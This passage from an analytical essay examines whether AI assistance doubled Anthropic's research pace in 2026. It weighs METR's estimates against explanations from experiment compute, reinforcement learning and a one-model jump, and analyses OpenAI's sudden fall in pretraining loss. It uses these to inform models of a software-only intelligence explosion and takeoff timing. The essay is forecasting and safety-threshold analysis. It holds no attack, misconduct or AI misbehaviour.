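If experiment compute stays on its old trend, a 2.8-fold gain in labour would, under Cotra's square-root rule, make software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, well short of doubling. The overall speedup is close to METR's estimate with all developers included, but below its main estimate. If Kwa's figure is roughly right and progress has doubled, something besides labour must have increased too.

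### How much of the acceleration is experiment compute

Experiment compute is the obvious candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

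If AI makes labour X times as productive and the company also increases experiment compute X-fold beyond its normal growth, software progress becomes X^0.55 × X^0.45 = X times as fast. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, attributing 44% directly to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The remaining 20% is still attributed to other factors, as in METR's estimate.

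With the extra compute, AI also doesn't have to make researchers as productive. Under this formula, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles relative to that trend. So if Anthropic increased its experiment compute 2.8-fold beyond trend, the labour increase Kwa estimates would be enough to roughly double overall progress, at least before ideas got harder to find.

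METR's public findings do not rule this out. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but a company can enlarge its experiments without enlarging its training runs. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, METR also did not foresee a significant shortage of experiment compute in the next 12 months. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to buy or reassign more. One researcher whom METR interviewed said they were now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code.

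The weak point is the assumption that additional compute never gets more expensive. A company has to buy the chips or take them from training and from paying customers. Suppose AI made labour ten times as productive but Anthropic could only double its experiment compute beyond trend. Labour would then account for 80% of their combined effect:

0.55 × ln 10 / (0.55 × ln 10 + 0.45 × ln 2) ≈ 0.80

Barlark reports Tadepalli's reply that for AI to reach 80%, the price of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He also doubts that a leading company would take a year to move its chips to where they were most useful.

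Money was probably not the main obstacle to increasing experiment compute. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year, and more revenue pays for more compute. But a company whose experiments already use most of its research compute can't increase them several-fold just by shrinking its training runs. Anthropic probably did increase experiment compute in response to AI, but by less than the amount given by Tadepalli's formula. AI's direct share would then be between his 44% and METR's 80%.

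Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could fairly credit AI with both the speedup and the extra compute, since Anthropic would have had neither without AI. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for a software-only intelligence explosion, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would get the labour but not the extra compute.

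Figures for experiment compute before and after October 2025 would settle most of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation, but a snapshot can't show whether growth sped up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion.

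### Whether reinforcement learning arrived late

nostalgebraist, who attributes both OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025 to reinforcement learning, doubts that AI's help was the main cause at all. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, yet Anthropic's later one looks much the same. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the first, the best models in the industry should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, and they aren't.

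The lower estimate with all developers included fits this explanation. OpenAI's models had already sped up during METR's baseline period, so including them makes the earlier trend steeper and the later acceleration smaller. METR's own reasons for the difference could also be right.

METR partly agrees about the timing. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra interprets this to mean that progress may have sped up for a mixture of reasons, but AI is now the main reason it is still fast. METR's evidence for its view is redacted, so nostalgebraist's objection has not been publicly answered.

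Some Anthropic researchers also pointed to other causes. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) counts 11 researchers whom METR quotes. One considered hiring the biggest factor, another put it in the top two, and a third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it wasn't AI.

The two explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. If the gain comes from scaling up reinforcement learning, it should level off once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, and dprkay suspects that point is near. If AI is doing more of the research with each new model, progress should keep getting faster.

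### Whether Mythos was a single jump

Anthropic's scores also rose sharply with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which belonged to a new family more capable than the company's Opus models. A single jump can make a steady trend look like an acceleration. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year, and halfway through the year a new kind of model adds 6 points at once. A straight line fitted to that year's scores has a slope of about 24 points a year, 1.6 times the old rate, even though scores rise no faster after the jump than before it.

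The unreleased models are the best evidence that the acceleration was more than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and no other change. Later internal models kept improving faster than the old trend, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, dprkay infers from their dates that some of them share a pretrained model with a public release, which would make them weaker evidence than their number suggests.

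dprkay agrees that METR has ruled out a jump alone, but still finds it hard to believe there was no jump. Models with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards also match the scores well. In these, progress after Mythos was between 1.63 and 1.69 times as fast as before, depending on how long researchers needed to benefit from the new model. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

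That seems a reasonable compromise given how few models there are. It lowers the average acceleration over the year but makes the most recent trend more worrying, since a strengthening feedback loop would make the speed-up grow, as it does here from 1.5 to 2.

### How the result compares with earlier expectations

Many careful forecasters had expected much less than a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth in the time horizon would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending.

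Kwa's eight-parameter model from February 2026 implied even less. He assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of research tasks that January, which multiplies the labour available for each remaining task by 1.3 to 2. With his middle exponent of 0.2 on labour, AI would have made software progress only 6 to 15% faster. To double it without extra compute, AI would have needed to do about 97% of the work:

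(1 / (1 − 0.97))^0.2 ≈ 2

That doesn't fit METR's finding that AI still couldn't handle the most important parts of training on its own. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or experiment compute and other factors contributed a lot.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a value above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. By September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

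The threshold of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy counts progress as "dramatic acceleration" if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

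### What a doubling implies about r

In the equation for a software-only explosion, the growth rate of software efficiency A is A^(−b)R^m, where R is research input, and r is m/b. A sudden increase in R initially raises the growth rate by an amount that depends on m but not on b, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. A doubling of the growth rate on its own is therefore compatible with any value of r.

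The useful evidence is how much more research input the company needs to sustain the faster pace. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, and AI doubles the pace so that it grows ninefold. After a year, the software is three times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If r and m are both 1, further progress is also three times as hard. Research input then has to be six times its normal level to keep software progress at double speed, which takes 36 times the labour under Cotra's square-root rule.

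| Time at double speed | Labour needed if r = 1 | Labour needed if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Just starting | 4 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 12 times | 7 times |
| 12 months | 36 times | 12 times |

The 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff would fit an r of 1 if AI had been doubling software progress for six months, or an r of 2 if it had been doing so for a year. If the true gain after a year were only sevenfold, r would be about 4. The starting date is hard to choose because METR thinks other factors helped at the beginning, and the staff's estimate is too unreliable to support a precise value of r.

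If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend would have given it, every figure in the table would be half as large. The same reported labour gain would then imply a lower r.

Even a precise estimate of r would not be enough to predict what happens when the supply of chips stops growing. If labour and compute have equal weights, and better software only allows more copies of AI researchers to run, r must exceed 2 for software progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The values of r that fit the staff's reports are 2 or lower. But better models would also make each AI researcher more capable, which could strengthen the feedback loop enough for progress to accelerate.

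If training compute stopped growing, overall progress would also lose the direct contribution of larger training runs. If software and training compute normally contribute equally and software is now improving three times as fast as before, overall progress is twice its old pace. Without growth in training compute, it would immediately fall to 1.5 times the old pace, before any shortage of chips for experiments slowed software progress.

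Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the published scores fit a straight line with about 1.9 times the old slope, which would indicate a faster but constant pace. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little to distinguish a lasting one-time increase in pace from the start of an intelligence explosion.

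## The renewed fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, after barely moving for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase says the improvement began with GPT-5.3, and describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's figures show a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that started producing OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.5 to 2.1.

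### METR's two-line fit

The two lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to the record meet at a bend in February 2026. If t is the date in years, t_b the date of the bend and L_b the loss there, the lines are

before the bend: L = L_b + 0.022 × (t_b − t)

after the bend: L = L_b − 0.156 × (t − t_b)

The second slope is 7.1 times the first, and on it perplexity falls by about 14% a year instead of 2%.

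The size of the speedup is much less certain than the fact that loss began falling faster. Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is wide partly because loss was falling so slowly before the bend. If it had been falling by 0.016 a year instead of 0.022, the multiple would be almost ten, and at 0.039 it would be four. Only a handful of released models come after the bend, and they span about nine months, so an error of 0.02 in the last model's loss would change the second slope by about 0.027 a year. The fit leaves out the unreleased model, whose even lower loss is some independent evidence that the decline has continued.

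The choice of models also affects the contrast. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The first three models probably share a base or use very similar ones, so o1 and o3 flatten the first line but add little information about what a new pretraining run could have achieved. GPT-4.5 is a better starting point. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.876 in February 2025 to 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest, or by at least 0.066 a year. That is three times the earlier slope instead of seven times.

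### Why a scaling law predicts slowing

Under a standard scaling law, loss should have kept falling more and more slowly. Suppose effective compute grows by a constant factor G every year. With the floor E and exponent a used earlier,

yearly fall in loss ≈ a × ln G × (L − E)

The last term is the part of the loss that more compute can still remove. It shrinks as models improve, so the loss falls less each year unless growth in effective compute speeds up.

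For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast from the same level, ln G has to be 7.1 times as large, regardless of the scaling law's floor and exponent. A company whose effective compute had been doubling every year would need to increase it about 137-fold a year. No company can add chips that quickly, and nobody has measured software progress at that pace. Either OpenAI drew on growth that had accumulated earlier, or something changed the scaling law.

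### Larger runs after a two-year gap

gw's default explanation is accumulated growth. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the chips it had gathered in the meantime for a few increasingly large runs. gw thinks METR was wrong to leave this explanation out of its report.

The dates fit this explanation. OpenAI's Spud model appeared around the time of the bend, and gw estimates that five or six months separate it from the base model behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for another full run, or several overlapping ones. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was applying lessons from its troubled Shallotpeat model to a successor called Garlic.

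Effective compute also has to grow enough to produce the fall in loss. The table shows how much more effective compute OpenAI would need to lower its loss from 0.90 to 0.76 with an exponent of 0.05, and how many years that growth would take at 12-fold a year, the common estimate for early 2025.

| Assumed loss floor | Increase in effective compute | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29-fold | 1.4 |
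| 0.3 | 200-fold | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 5,500-fold | 3.5 |

Two years without scaling and the nine months after the bend add up to 2.75 years of growth, which is enough if the floor is below about 0.4. If the floor is higher, OpenAI would need another source of progress. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor as one of the measure's problems.

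Larger runs and better methods would both use up a backlog, but a larger run moves a model further along the existing scaling curve, while a better method lowers the loss for the same compute. The plot against training compute that Raschka asked for would distinguish the two.

Some of the two years of research that had not yet lowered the loss probably went into making models cheaper. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4 at a much lower price, so OpenAI had found better methods and used them to cut costs. When it later trained a large model with those methods, the loss would have fallen all at once. Nvidia server racks with more shared memory, which OpenAI was still installing in 2026, also make models as large as GPT-4.5 cheaper to run.

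Anthropic's experience suggests that better methods can improve models a lot without very large training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a post on X in which Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each, often far less. GPT-4.5 probably took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company can now build a much better model with under half the training compute, though OpenAI may have relied more on size.

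### Better data and AI-assisted research

Better data could lower loss just as a better method could. But Patel and Han measured a 12-fold saving from better text over six years, which is only about 1.5-fold a year. That rate is far too slow to cause the bend, so better data could explain the bend only if OpenAI's data improved suddenly.

OpenAI's test sample consists of code, where a sudden improvement is easier to believe because a developer can put more code in the training mix. If the sample includes AI-written code, later models might also predict it better because they have trained on more of such code. Ivanov's tests on open-weight models are evidence against a large distortion, but they can't rule out an unusual change in OpenAI's training mix. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its loss on web pages, scientific papers and other text alongside its loss on code.

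Of the possible explanations, AI-assisted research would have the most serious consequences, because it could keep loss falling quickly. It fits the later part of the decline better than the start, because a model released in February or March 2026 depended on methods and data that researchers had mostly chosen in 2025, when AI agents were less useful.

The size of the bend is also a problem for this explanation. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. A similar speed-up at OpenAI would have raised its yearly fall in loss from 0.022 to about 0.044, far short of 0.156. AI may have contributed, but to account for the bend on its own, it would have needed a much larger effect than anyone has measured.

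The explanations lead to different expectations for the next few models.

| Main cause | What should happen to loss next | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | It falls more slowly once the largest runs use all the chips OpenAI can spare | Training compute for each base model |
| Two years of human research | It drops once at equal compute, then improves at a more normal rate | Old and new methods compared at equal compute |
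| Better data | It falls faster on the kinds of text that OpenAI added | Loss on several kinds of text |
| AI-assisted research | It keeps falling quickly, or speeds up, at several companies | Repeated comparisons at equal compute as AI does more of the research |

Larger training runs and accumulated research probably explain most of the renewed fall in loss, since they account for its timing and size without any new mechanism. AI's help with research may have become important by the second half of 2026, when OpenAI had much better models to use.

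### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones, according to 机器之心, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

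METR updated its post after seeing the curve. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less distinct than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had fallen more steadily before 2026.

Each company measures loss on its own code, so a reader can compare only the slopes, as oaoage explains. Even that comparison can be misleading, because if one company's code contains twice as much removable loss, the same improvement produces twice the yearly fall. Comparing each company's slope with its own earlier slope is safer, because the scale of the test then largely cancels out.

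Comparing the two companies helps separate the possible causes of the acceleration. A two-year backlog at OpenAI can't speed up Anthropic's pretraining, so any acceleration at Anthropic needs a different cause, such as AI's help, better data or more compute. Suppose Anthropic's rate doubled while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. If the causes of Anthropic's doubling also doubled OpenAI's rate, OpenAI's return to scaling would have to explain the remaining factor of 3.5. The doubling is only an example, since the published comparison describes Anthropic's acceleration but doesn't give a multiple.

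If the acceleration at Anthropic depends mostly on the November model, it could be the result of a single large training run. McCandlish's remark about small training runs doesn't rule this out, because it covers only released models.

### Loss broke trend and the capability indices did not

In a research note of 5 December, reported by Techkoll, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich point out that the sevenfold change hasn't shown up in other measures of progress, though it should have. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Two years earlier, the ECI trend that Epoch AI tracks had sped up while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

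The three researchers' proposed answer is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, a skill that both indices reward. Two models may predict text equally well, but one can turn 50,000 tokens of reasoning into a correct answer while the other repeats itself without making progress. The researchers suggest that the balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

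Anthropic's older models fit this idea fairly well. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The seven-point gain came with 3.7, the company's first reasoning model, but the three-point gain came before it, so other kinds of post-training must matter too. GPT-4.5 likewise scored well below o3 despite having a lower loss.

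The proposal explains how a capability index can rise without lower loss, but it is less clear why the index didn't rise faster when loss began falling faster. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, ECI rose about seven points as loss fell by 0.08. At that rate, falling loss would have added about 2 points a year before February 2026 and 14 points a year afterwards. But the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year in both periods, so better use of tokens and other later training would have added around 12 points a year before February 2026 and almost nothing afterwards.

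It would be a strange coincidence for one source of progress to fade just as the other recovered. The puzzle gets worse if we estimate the gain in score per unit of loss from GPT-4.5, which scored 8.8 points above GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 2026 decline in loss should have added almost 50 points a year. Some of GPT-4.5's advantage must have come from other improvements, but the true rate could easily lie between this one and the earlier estimate.

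The missing break could have other explanations. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic now leads the frontier, as OpenAI did before. If the researchers looked for a break in the best score from any company, they could have missed an improvement at OpenAI while its models were catching up. OpenAI may also need several rounds of reinforcement learning to draw out what its new base models can do. In that case, scores would rise faster in 2027 even if loss stopped falling.

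Testing models under a tight, fixed limit on output tokens would help show whether METR's researchers are right. If they are, scores should have risen slowly until 2026 and then faster, roughly tracking the fall in loss. If scores also sped up in 2024, reinforcement learning must have improved the models in ways that don't depend on long answers.

### What this changes in takeoff models

A forecaster who lowered the returns to pretraining because of OpenAI's 2023–2025 record may have mistaken one company's pause for a property of the technology. The size of the possible error is easy to estimate. Assume a loss floor of 0.5 and effective compute that grows 12-fold a year. The slow decline of 0.022 a year then implies an exponent of about 0.022:

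0.022 / (0.4 × ln 12) ≈ 0.022

The 0.4 is the removable part of the loss at the time. Over the whole period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in November 2026, about 3.7 years, the same assumptions give

ln(0.41 / 0.26) / (3.7 × ln 12) ≈ 0.05

Including 2026 more than doubles the estimated exponent. Assuming a loss floor of 0.3 or zero gives smaller exponents, but adding 2026 still roughly doubles them. If the true exponent is 0.05 and Davidson's gap is 10,000-fold, using the estimate without 2026 would have widened the gap to about a billion-fold. At half an order of magnitude a year and without AI's help, crossing that wider gap would take 18 years instead of eight.

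Fitting only the months since February 2026 would cause the opposite error. With a floor of 0.5, the exponent would be near 0.2 and the gap would shrink to about one order of magnitude. A modeller should use the full record, data from several companies and, above all, the compute behind each model. Without the compute figures, even 0.05 is only an illustration, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast its effective compute grew.

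The reversal also shows how quickly a company can use up a backlog. In response to Pachocki's suggestion that companies limit how low they let loss go, Larsen and colleagues, who work on takeoff forecasts at the AI Futures Project, argue that a company under such a limit would keep finding better algorithms and could later catch up to close to its original trend. OpenAI's record looks like an unplanned version of this. A takeoff model that averages progress into a steady rate would predict the date of the catch-up roughly correctly but overestimate how long it took.

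They also think it is plausible that existing base models are good enough for later training to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. If so, the most important stage of takeoff could begin even if pretraining loss never fell again. They say the extent to which further progress after pretraining depends on better base models is unclear.

Pachocki expects progress in pretraining to speed up further. He writes that as soon as 2027, pretraining could conceivably see many fundamental advances in quick succession, as mathematics has. According to Lorica, he also expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. His access to OpenAI's internal results gives the forecast some weight, but the word "conceivably" makes it tentative. A few months of falling loss don't show that AI can find new training algorithms as well as it finds proofs, which a computer can check.

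He also expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. That threshold is more speculative, since nobody predicted the earlier ones, a point Eliezer Yudkowsky made about OpenAI's chart in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months at the 2026 rate, or in a year and a half to two years at the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year. OpenAI's next few base models should show fairly soon whether the fast decline came mainly from a backlog.
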